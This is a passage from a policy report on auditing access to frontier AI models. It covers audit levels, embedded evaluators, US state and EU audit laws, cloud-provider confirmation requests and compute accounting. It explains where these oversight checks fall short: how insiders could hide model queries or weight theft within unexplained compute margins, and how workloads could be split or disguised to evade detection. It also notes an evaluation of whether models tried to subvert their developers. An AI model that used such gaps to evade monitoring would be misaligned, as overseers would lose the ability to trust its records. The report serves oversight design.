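At levels 1 and 2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Level 1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather directly and repeat some of the company's own tests, but they still assume that the samples are representative. These audits could be good enough to catch a lone employee whom the company also wants to catch, but not company leaders who are hiding their own use of a model. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies, so the audits they consider realistic soon would probably miss the exclusive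 access that worries Forethought.

Auditors at the lower levels must also trust the company about its computing power. A level 2 auditor sees records of how the company allocated it, but Brundage and colleagues expect that the auditor will probably have to accept claims about its use unchecked, because compute accounting (matching total capacity against declared uses) is technically hard. This is a serious gap for an access audit because total compute is an access log's closest equivalent to a closing balance.

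At level 3 the auditor may examine any system, process or decision, and someone other than the auditee pays. Such an audit should uncover most concealment. But the only hidden computing that Brundage and colleagues expect it to reveal is major training runs, which use a great many chips for a long time. An executive who privately questions a finished model uses a tiny fraction of that computing power. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to find "relatively small" hidden uses of a trained model only at level 4, and even these may involve far more computing than one evening's conversation.

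Brundage and colleagues call level 4 infeasible today and level 3 at least very difficult. The table's dates for these two levels depend on significant investment starting soon, and they describe those dates as uncertain and their cost estimates as loose. Several of the more than 40 contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could benefit if audits became common, so their admission that the cheaper audits can rule out little is more credible.

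### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could observe training, talk to staff, and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

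Giving evaluators the same access as employees would improve an access audit. An evaluator who spends months in the building can learn about systems that no document mentions and look at logs that nobody has prepared for inspection. But the evaluator would probably still miss whatever the company's leaders hide from employees.

OpenAI signed the first access agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI decides what to provide based on what each evaluation needs. This can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models, and discussions with staff. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company.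 In length and depth, this arrangement looks closest to level 2.

OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. They don't audit who used a model and why, but they also depend on complete records. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. Evidence for this has to come from records of that use, so if some sessions are missing, Apollo can support the claim only for the recorded ones.

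Apollo also may not publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally vouches for it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to vouch for something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Asking for independent proof is sensible, and a financial auditor would want it too. A formal statement from OpenAI is much weaker evidence because it is only the auditee's word. The rule could also keep an employee's true account out of the published report if no document supports it, although Apollo could still alert readers by reporting that OpenAI declined to vouch for something.

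Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly, and is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the AI company. In most financial audits, the audited company also pays the auditor, so payment alone doesn't disqualify an evaluator. A separate commercial partnership is harder to defend, because the evaluator could lose far more than the fee if it reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

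Evaluators and companies have also disagreed about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This might protect trade secrets, but few employees would tell an evaluator about a hidden server while a colleague was listening.

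Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, contrast a few embedded evaluators with extensive access with a larger group of outside auditors who have more independence but less access. They cite the outside inquiry into OpenAI's July incident, in which three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, as an example of the limits auditors can face. Their experiments suggest that access matters most when the auditee may be cheating. In one, a simulated auditor had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive in that experiment, whereas more data and computing power mattered more in a test for unfair treatment of different groups. They trained 1,500 small models for the cheating experiment, so the result may not carry over to large commercial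 ones. The experiment also tested detection of false answers, which the auditor could examine, and did not test detection of requests missing from a log.

### What pledges and laws require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Auditors of other companies might also want records from Google, which runs a large cloud business, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI. But the pledges NPR describes concern each signatory's own systems.

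Illinois has gone further than any other US state. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of frontier AI to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. It applies to those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million, including those of affiliates. The act covers some of what an access audit would examine. Each developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied and assesses its internal controls. But the developer writes the framework, so the auditor has little to test on logging if the developer commits to little there.

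The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but weaken the audit. US auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years so that inspectors can check their work. An AI company's auditor who can't keep a copy of this year's log also can't compare it with next year's version to see whether someone has changed earlier entries.

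The developer must publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state. It must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which is small for a company with revenues above $500 million.

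Illinois also forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a joint business group like Anthropic's and Accenture's would count. The act protects employees who handle serious safety risks when they report violations or dangers to state or federal authorities, or to certain people within the company. It does not list the outside auditor, though other Illinois whistleblower laws may help. An employee who wants to tell the auditor about an unlogged server might therefore be safer telling the state.

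California has so far regulated AI auditors instead of requiring audits. Its governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set up, by the start of 2028, a process for designating expert organisations that can assess AI risks. It expressly does not require developers to hire these organisations. A court may consider an audit that followed the recognised standards as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, which might encourage some developers to get audited. The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

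New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not require independent audits either, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Audits could still spread, since the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, has put them on the federal agenda too.

The European Union relies more on a regulator than on private auditors. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Providers that refuse or supply misleading information risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start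 date for these powers. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

### Whether an outsider has to answer

None of these arrangements seems to give an auditor the power to demand records from a cloud provider or chip maker. The Illinois act comes closest, because its phrase "all materials reasonably necessary" is not limited to materials in the developer's possession, so an auditor could argue that it covers a cloud provider's usage records. But the audit provisions place duties only on the developer and the auditor, and only the developer can be penalized for failing to have an audit, so a cloud provider that ignored an auditor's request would not violate them. SB 813 doesn't give auditors any power to demand records, even from the developers they audit. The embedded evaluators depend on what each AI company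 agrees to share, and their contracts with that company can't oblige a third company to answer.

The AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about a model only from that model's provider. Some cloud companies also provide general-purpose models, and the Commission could ask them about those, but it would need another legal basis to make them answer questions about a customer's model. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission a broader power. It can require information about a suspected violation from any business that may reasonably be aware of it, not just from the platform under investigation. A similar clause for AI models would let the Commission demand information about a customer's model directly from the cloud provider.

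Regulators with general investigative powers can already get records from outsiders in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies, and it can demand documents from anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant ones. In Illinois, the attorney general has to go to court to collect penalties under the act, and parties to a lawsuit can normally subpoena records from third parties. An auditor doing a routine annual check has neither power. Both are more likely to be used once somebody suspects a violation, whereas a bank confirmation is useful because the auditor sends it even when nothing seems wrong.

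Auditors of AI companies could still obtain confirmations from third parties that have no legal duty to reply. As commenters told the PCAOB, third parties have no legal duty to reply to financial auditors either. Banks usually answer because their customer has authorised them to and because replying is an established part of their business. An AI company could likewise authorise its suppliers to answer its auditor and write a duty to reply into their contracts. An auditor in Illinois might reasonably ask for such an authorisation as part of the access that the Illinois General Assembly has guaranteed. If the company refused without a good reason, the auditor could draw an adverse inference, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and explain in the published report which outside records the company had prevented it from obtaining.

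## Cloud providers as confirming parties

If an AI company authorised its suppliers to answer its auditor, the auditor would probably write first to the cloud provider, which owns the data centres where the AI company rents its machines. The provider has to bill for those machines and keep them running, so it has records that the AI company did not write. Some of these would be very useful in an access audit, but they contain much less information about people than about machines.

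### What a provider records for itself

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what cloud providers record, based on interviews and on the privacy policies of large and small providers. At the account level, a provider holds the customer's name, billing address and payment details, and the times and IP addresses of logins. Customers supply much of this themselves and can falsify it. An auditor already knows who the AI company is, so these records would mainly help to find a second account that an executive opened under another name, for example by showing that both accounts used the same credit card.

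A cloud provider has records of how many accelerators (chips specialised for AI work) it assigned to a customer, of what type, and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter these records. They are a provider's closest equivalent to a bank balance, since a provider that undercounted would lose money. But providers rent out some machines by the second or hour and reserve others for days or months, and a customer normally pays for a reserved machine even when it sits idle. The bill for a machine reserved in March therefore shows that the company could have run a model on it that month, but not whether it did.

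Measurements of activity fill part of that gap. Providers track power use and the traffic between machines to keep their equipment healthy, and some also track how hard each accelerator is working. Such data could show that a machine the company described as idle was busy all night, and may also indicate the kind of work. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, that told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Even a perfect classifier would not help much with access, because an executive plotting a coup and a researcher testing a chatbot would both appear to be running a finished model.

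Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a group of machines, and sometimes charge for it. These records give the auditor some outside evidence about the copying of weights, which otherwise leaves little trace. If a thief sent a two-terabyte model out of the data centre, the meters would record two extra terabytes of outgoing traffic, and perhaps where it went. If the company sent out 500 terabytes that day for ordinary reasons, the theft would add only 0.4%, which nobody would notice without looking for large single transfers. The provider also can't tell weights from any other big file. The meters would not record a copy that stays on the company's rented machines, though it might add to the storage bill.

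Administrative actions on the account are better recorded. When someone starts a server, deletes a disk or changes who may open a storage area, the command goes through the provider's own control system, and large providers typically log such commands automatically. They often log reads of stored files only if the customer turns that logging on, so the auditee decides whether the more useful record exists. The log also identifies a credential rather than a person. If the AI company manages access to its models with its own software, most of the relevant changes happen in that software, where the provider doesn't see them.

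The innermost layer is content, meaning the code, the data, and the text of requests and responses. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud services are normally designed so that the provider cannot keep or inspect any of it. If the AI company keeps its access log on the provider's disks, the provider could confirm that a file existed on 14 March and how large it was, but could not confirm that the log was complete.

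### Three hosting arrangements

All this assumes that the AI company rents machines and runs its own software on them. *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes the definition of this kind of service in a US rule proposed that year. Under that definition, the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, but typically not the underlying hardware. The provider's view is therefore limited, because an employee's question to an unreleased model goes to software that the AI company controls, on a machine that the provider only keeps running.

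How much the provider can see of such a machine also depends on the contract. The provider often runs a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the customer's operating system that lets it manage the machine and measure its activity. Other customers rent "bare metal", without a hypervisor, and manage all the software themselves. The provider then has to rely on what it can observe from outside the machine, such as power use, and from the network, which it still controls.

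Sometimes the provider itself serves the AI company's model to customers. A bank that already buys computing from a cloud company, for example, might send its questions to a model through that company's service and pay for both on the same bill. The provider can count these requests and identify the account that sent each one. Depending on its settings and contracts, it may also hold the text. This comes closest to confirming individual log entries. Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their study but note that the same approach could help regulate them. These records are less useful for an access audit because the requests come from paying customers, not the AI company's employees.

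If the AI company owns its data centres, the auditor has no cloud provider to ask. The data-centre staff keep much the same records as a cloud provider would, but they work for the company being audited, so their answers are internal evidence.

Heim and colleagues reported that, in early 2024, Google built data centres for its own products, Meta used its computing mainly for itself, OpenAI worked closely with Microsoft, and Anthropic worked closely with Amazon and Google. As of late 2026, Google and Meta probably still use mostly their own machines, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably still rent much of their capacity. But one company can use several arrangements at once. Anthropic and OpenAI rent machines and also sell their models through cloud companies' services, and an AI company that rents most of its machines can still build its own data centre. An auditor should therefore classify each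 cluster, or group of linked machines, rather than each company. If a company kept its unreleased models on the one cluster it owned, confirmations about the others would miss the use that matters most.

### A model confirmation request

An auditor could request confirmation from a cloud provider much as they would from a bank. The AI company would authorise the reply, the auditor would find the right department without the company's help, and the form would leave the figures blank for the provider to fill in. The provider's own records could answer the following six questions, but not much more.

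| Question to the provider | What an answer would prove about access | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which accounts did the company, its affiliates or anyone paying for them hold with you this year? | Where to look for machines that the access log should cover | Accounts under names that neither the provider nor the auditor connects with the company |
| 2. Which accelerators did you assign to each account, and between which dates? | On which machines someone could have run a model | Whether anyone did |
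| 3. When did your own measurements show that these machines were working? | That something ran at a given time | Which model it was, and for whom |
| 4. Which large transfers of data left these machines, when, and for which addresses? | Whether a file big enough to be the weights crossed the provider's meters | What the file contained, and copies that moved in small pieces |
| 5. Which credentials changed access to storage or switched off logging in your control system? | That somebody with a given credential changed the settings | Who used the credential, and changes inside the company's own software |
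| 6. If you serve the company's models to customers, how many requests did you count for each version? | How many outside requests the log should contain from this source | All use by the company's employees |

The letter should also ask the provider to mark any figure that it got from the AI company rather than measured itself. Otherwise the auditor might mistake the AI company's own records for independent confirmation.

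The first two questions test completeness as well as existence. If the company says its log covers twelve clusters and the provider lists thirteen, the auditor has found a cluster where someone could have used a model without leaving a log entry. The company might explain that engineers rented the thirteenth for two weeks in March to test new hardware. The answer to question 3 could cast doubt on this explanation, for example if the machines were busy only on weekday evenings, long after the engineers said they had finished. The auditor would then have good reason to demand the cluster's software records and interview whoever ordered it. As with banks, this works only if the auditor knows which providers to ask.

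The cloud provider's answers on the form could not establish whether employee 4471 queried build 12 at 22:41. The provider could confirm that the company had the machine that evening and that it was running. It would give the same answer if the employee had made no query, because the machine could have been serving hundreds of her colleagues. The provider also could not tell if someone had deleted her request from the log, because it never had its own record of the request.

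### The case for relying on providers

Heim and colleagues wrote the fullest early case for giving providers a formal part in overseeing AI. They propose that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers claim, and enforce rules by cutting off violators. Record keeping only requires providers to retain data that they mostly collect anyway. Verification takes more effort because providers have to compare that data with what a customer has declared. Heim and colleagues give the example of a developer that claims to have trained several small models instead of a single large one that it would have had to report. The provider checks whether the developer's usage fits that claim.

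The argument for using cloud providers as confirming parties rests partly on precedent, since governments already require banks to verify their customers and look out for suspicious payments, and airlines to keep passenger records. It also rests on the small number of companies that can supply computing on the scale that the most advanced models need. Each typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator could learn a lot from a handful of firms. Records that a provider keeps routinely would also help investigators after an incident, when the developer's own records may be inadequate.

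Customers can try to disguise their work, for instance by splitting it among several providers or by running it inefficiently to change its pattern. Heim and colleagues argue that disguise is expensive. A training run can cost tens of millions of dollars, so even a modest loss of efficiency is a deterrent. They also calculate that a developer might have to split one run among more than ten providers to stay under a threshold set for the next generation of models.

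That reply is convincing for training but not for access. Someone who privately questions a finished model doesn't have to disguise the activity or sacrifice efficiency, because the questions blend in with the cluster's other work. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works best against risks from large-scale training and deployment. An access auditor could use it to establish which machines existed and roughly what they were for, but would need other evidence of who used the models on them.

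### Know-your-customer rules

The idea of using providers in this way grew out of a narrower proposal. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, urged the US government to make providers identify customers who use very large amounts of computing, as banks must identify account holders. Providers would keep records on these customers and report any who matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim argued that this would have little effect on privacy because providers already know how much computing each customer uses. They also suggested that large technology companies might have to keep similar records on their internal use, which would at least leave something to inspect where there is no outside provider. But they dealt only with developing models and set aside running finished ones, which is what most entries in an access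 log are about.

US officials had already been working on customer checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers to hide where their attacks came from. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. Cloud companies resisted, as The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* reported. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that combined these checks with a new reporting duty from President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), providers would have had to find out who ultimately owned each account and report any transaction in which a foreign customer might train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

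The trade group i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that providers should be able to rely on their customers' own certifications about AI models when deciding what to report. This is understandable, since a provider that can't look inside its customers' machines has little else to go on. But an auditor who received a confirmation based on those certifications would only be getting the auditee's own claims repeated by the provider, as EY got Wirecard's claims from its trustee.

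The rule seems never to have taken effect. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later a policy tracker entry, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, still listed the responses as under review. An archived copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also lists the rule as "proposed". Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

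BIS (2026) announced a different rule, which controls remote access to advanced chips and is meant to stop restricted foreign companies from renting abroad what they may not import. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters are also expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

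WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule presumes that an exporter knows of a violation if the data centre can't or won't give enough information. National Law Review more mildly calls this a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Under either reading, silence counts against the party that wants the deal, whereas in a negative confirmation it counts as agreement. An access auditor could likewise treat any cluster whose provider won't answer as unverified. The rule won't produce much evidence for such an audit, because it concerns which companies rent computing abroad, not what a US developer's staff do with their own models.

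### Providers with a stake in the AI company

A confirming party should be independent of the auditee, and the largest cloud providers often aren't. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues argue that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024. A smaller provider that earns most of its revenue from a single AI company may also be reluctant to report anything that would embarrass that company.

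The conflict affects some of the provider's answers more than others. The provider earns revenue from machine hours, and its financial auditor examines that revenue, so a provider that hid a rented cluster might also have to falsify its accounts. No such check applies to logs of administrative actions or to machines that the provider lends for free. The conflict also depends on whose misconduct the auditor is investigating. An investor has good reason to help catch an engineer who is stealing the weights, since the theft would damage its investment, but much less reason to help expose the chief executive.

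Heim and colleagues suggest remedies including protection for whistleblowers, spot checks on the providers themselves, licences that depend on good conduct, and limits on the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. These would need a regulator. An auditor acting alone can at least state in the report that the provider has a stake, and ask to see the underlying billing and measurement records instead of accepting a summary.

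A company cannot provide third-party confirmation about itself. For developers that run their own data centres, Heim and colleagues propose that regulators consider direct inspections, and they point to the similar difficulty of supervising corporations that run their own banks. An inspector can count machines and read meters on site, but this is first-hand evidence, closer to what an auditor gets by attending a stock count than by asking a bank to confirm a balance.

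### Confidentiality and encryption

Cloud customers pay for privacy as well as computing power. Providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except when necessary to keep the service running or obey the law. Even usage figures can be sensitive, because a rival who learned that a company had just reserved 50,000 accelerators could guess that it was about to train a new model.

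An AI company can waive its own confidentiality by authorising the provider to answer, and the auditor can promise to keep the figures private, as financial auditors do. The provider could also confirm only that the auditor's list of clusters was complete, without giving any numbers. That would reveal less, but the provider might confirm the list without checking it, as can happen when a financial confirmation form already states the balance. Where the provider serves the model to its own customers, the AI company's permission isn't enough, because the requests belong to those customers. An auditor could avoid most of that problem by asking only for the number of requests per model version, not their text.

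AI companies have good reasons to use encryption to hide their models from the cloud provider. One of the provider's administrators might steal the weights, or a government might order the provider to hand over data. Heim and colleagues note that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to obtain access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, could protect against both dangers. But the more a company hides from its provider this way, the less the provider can confirm about what runs on its machines.

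When the AI company runs its own software, the auditor loses little, because the provider wasn't supposed to look at the content. The provider would still know which machines it had rented out and for how long, and could measure their power use and the data leaving them. The loss is greater when the provider serves the model, since it might be able to produce only a count of requests, where before it could have produced the requests themselves. Heim and colleagues say the same sealed hardware could let a company prove selected facts about its work, such as which tests it ran on a model, without revealing anything else. They add that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

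A cloud provider that can read everything could confirm individual requests, including those that an administrator at the AI company had deleted. But the provider's staff could also read the requests and perhaps copy the model, so the auditor would have to check their access too.

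## Compute invoices and electricity records as a check on totals

A cloud provider knows roughly how much computing its machines did, though it usually can't tell an auditor who asked a model what. An auditor can use such figures to check whether the totals in an AI company's records are plausible, as financial auditors do when they compare payroll with an estimate. They call this a reasonableness test. It requires a trustworthy estimate of the total, but no outside party to confirm individual entries.

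### Subtracting declared uses from measured use

Applied to AI, the test is compute accounting:

residual = measured capacity used − sum of declared uses

The company declares what its machines did, such as training a model, serving customers or answering its own staff. The auditor uses other sources to work out the total amount of computing the machines did, then subtracts the declared work. If the remainder is small, there is little room for undeclared work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents this as a way for a developer to show that it never trained a model above some size. The developer would prove that its smaller jobs used up the full capacity of its data centres.

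Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out a detailed version of this check for treaties between states that distrust each other. They argue that computing power is easier to account for than datasets and algorithms, which take up very little space, because high-end chips have few other uses and fill large buildings.

The difficulty is that the two sides of the subtraction come in different units. Meters and invoices give electricity or hours, while a company may describe a training run by its number of operations (single additions or multiplications). One of the conversions that Baker and colleagues propose is:

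chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × the share of that maximum achieved)

Suppose a company declares a training run of 10^25 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 7.1 × 10^18 operations an hour. The run would take 2.8 million chip-hours at 50% of the maximum rate, or 3.5 million at 40%. If an auditor assumes 50% when the true figure is 40%, a fifth of the chip-hours will appear unexplained even though the company has hidden nothing. If the auditor assumes 40% when the true figure is 50%, the company could use 0.7 million chip-hours in secret.

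Efficiency can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high efficiency, which makes hiding work harder but produces more false alarms. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the auditor doesn't allow for the repeated calculations, a third of the work looks undeclared.

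### Who holds the outside figures

The company itself declares the uses, so the test depends on getting the total from somebody else. Suppliers' records are one source, and public estimates are another. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, explains in its *Methodology* how it estimates the power of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | Accuracy |
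|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoice | Cloud provider | Accelerators rented, and for how long | Near exact for billed hours, which include idle ones |
| Chip purchases | Chip maker or server seller | How many accelerators the company bought | Near exact if the seller confirms the units, but rough if the auditor works from spending |
| Utility bill | Electricity supplier or landlord | Energy that the whole site used | Meter error is normally below 1%, but the bill includes cooling and other overheads |
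| Independent estimate | Epoch AI and similar groups | Power that a site could draw | Within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time |

An auditor should ask the chip seller for the number of units, because discounts make it hard to infer from the amount paid. Epoch AI's *Estimation* assumes that large buyers get 15% off. A company that got this discount would have about 18% more chips than its spending would buy at list prices. Even a confirmed number may overstate how many chips the company is using, since chips can sit in storage, break, or move to another owner.

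The electricity supplier would make a good confirming party because it keeps its own books and wants to be paid. But the bill may go to someone other than the auditee. Epoch AI lists the data centre Colossus 1 as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic, so Anthropic's auditor would need a competitor's cooperation. Some sites also generate their own power, for example with gas turbines, and the auditor would need fuel records for those. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They suggest comparing the metered power with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

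The main advantage of Epoch AI's estimates is that they need no one's permission. Epoch counts cooling units in satellite images and works out how much heat they could remove. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the estimates can change a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Epoch raised its power estimate for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from 421 to 618 megawatts (MW) on 28 October 2026. On 6 November, it cut its estimate of computing capacity at Huawei's Wuhu site by almost half after revising which chips it believed were there, but barely changed the power estimate.

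Such estimates are better for finding a data centre that the company left off its list than for measuring what happened in the ones it declared. They are incomplete even for finding undeclared sites, since Epoch puts its coverage at about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity and often doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use.

### What an unexplained 1% could hide

In September 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, with about 946 MW for its computing equipment. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken it at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Suppose an AI company has a site the size of Colossus 2 to itself and runs it at full power, and the auditor has reliable meters on the computing equipment alone. The company declares 560 MW for training, 290 MW for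 customers and 86.5 MW for its own staff and their AI agents:

946 − (560 + 290 + 86.5) = 9.5 MW

The residual is 1% of the total. To estimate how many accelerators it could run, the auditor needs the power used per accelerator, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI recorded an expansion at Abilene on 1 November that added 206 MW and 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 2.04 kilowatts (kW) per chip. A November expansion at Meta's Aiken site works out to 2.2 kW per chip. Much of this is overhead. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server adds 53% to the power of the chips, and that equipment such as network switches adds another 14% to the power of the servers. At 2 kW each, the 9.5 MW residual would run about 4,700 accelerators.

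How many conversations with a model could these handle at once? Baker and colleagues give figures for a model with 70 billion parameters, from which it follows that an H100 working at its theoretical maximum could process about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Epoch's figures for Abilene imply that a B300 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. Assume that the chips achieve 10% of their maximum and that each session produces 50 tokens a second:

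4,700 × 2.5 × 14,000 × 10% ÷ 50 ≈ 330,000 sessions

A model ten times as large would reduce this to about 33,000, or to about 3,300 if the chips achieved only 1% of their maximum speed. These figures are based on theoretical chip speeds, not measurements of a working service, and they omit the computation needed to process long prompts, so only their order of magnitude is informative.

For comparison, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A 1% gap at one very large site could plausibly hide a second AI workforce of similar size. The comparison is rough, because agents often wait for other programs to finish and Anthropic's models may be larger or smaller than the ones assumed here.

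The gap also leaves room for some training. If the 4,700 accelerators ran at half their maximum speed, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training, they could do 10^26 operations in about 100 days. A run above that size can bring a developer under the Illinois audit law. A run ten times larger would need about 95 MW to finish in the same time. Compute accounting should reveal a gap that large if the meters are good.

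Even 1% is optimistic, because Meta found that the speed of its machines varied by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3, according to Baker and colleagues. The uncertainty is much larger for an auditor who has only the utility bill. Epoch assumes that a site's peak power draw is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment if a company such as Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. For a site with 946 MW of computing equipment, the two assumptions give totals of 1,135 and 1,324 MW. The 189 MW difference is 20 times the residual in the example, so the auditor would need separate meters for the computing equipment.

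### Materiality and single acts of misuse

A financial auditor might well ignore a 1% difference. Many auditors set materiality, the size below which an error is too small to matter, at about 5% of profit before tax, or about $10 million for a company that earns $200 million. This makes sense for money because one dollar is worth the same as another. A small error usually does little harm, and the auditor can add up many small errors.

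Access to a powerful model, however, can matter a great deal even when it uses little electricity. Suppose an executive uses eight accelerators for an hour to question an unreleased model in private, which is probably more than one conversation needs. That takes about 16 kilowatt-hours. The site in the example uses 22.7 million kilowatt-hours a day, so the executive's share is 0.00007%, about 14,000 times smaller than the 1% residual. But a single answer that explains how to break into a power grid could matter more than millions of ordinary coding requests.

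Copying the weights takes almost no accelerator time, so an employee who copies a finished model to a drive won't change that day's residual. The cloud provider's meters for outgoing data are more likely to record the theft.

Substantial technical projects can also fit within the margin. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an experiment in which models had 48 hours and up to 12,500 H100-hours of computing for specialised protein-design work. The 4,700 unexplained accelerators could have supplied about 45 projects of that size in the same 48 hours. Protein design has many good uses, but someone developing a weapon might not need more computing than one of these projects.

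Financial auditors make exceptions to their minimum error size for small errors that are serious by nature, such as a false entry that conceals a bribe. An access auditor would have to make the same exception for almost any misuse of a dangerous model, and so would effectively have no minimum.

Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities, and they don't claim that their methods would catch a private conversation. They recognise that someone could stay just under the limit in two ways at once, for example by combining a hidden cluster with undeclared work on a known one. They suggest a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each. This helps against bulk use, but a conversation needs far fewer chips than even the halved threshold.

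### When the hours match but the purpose is false

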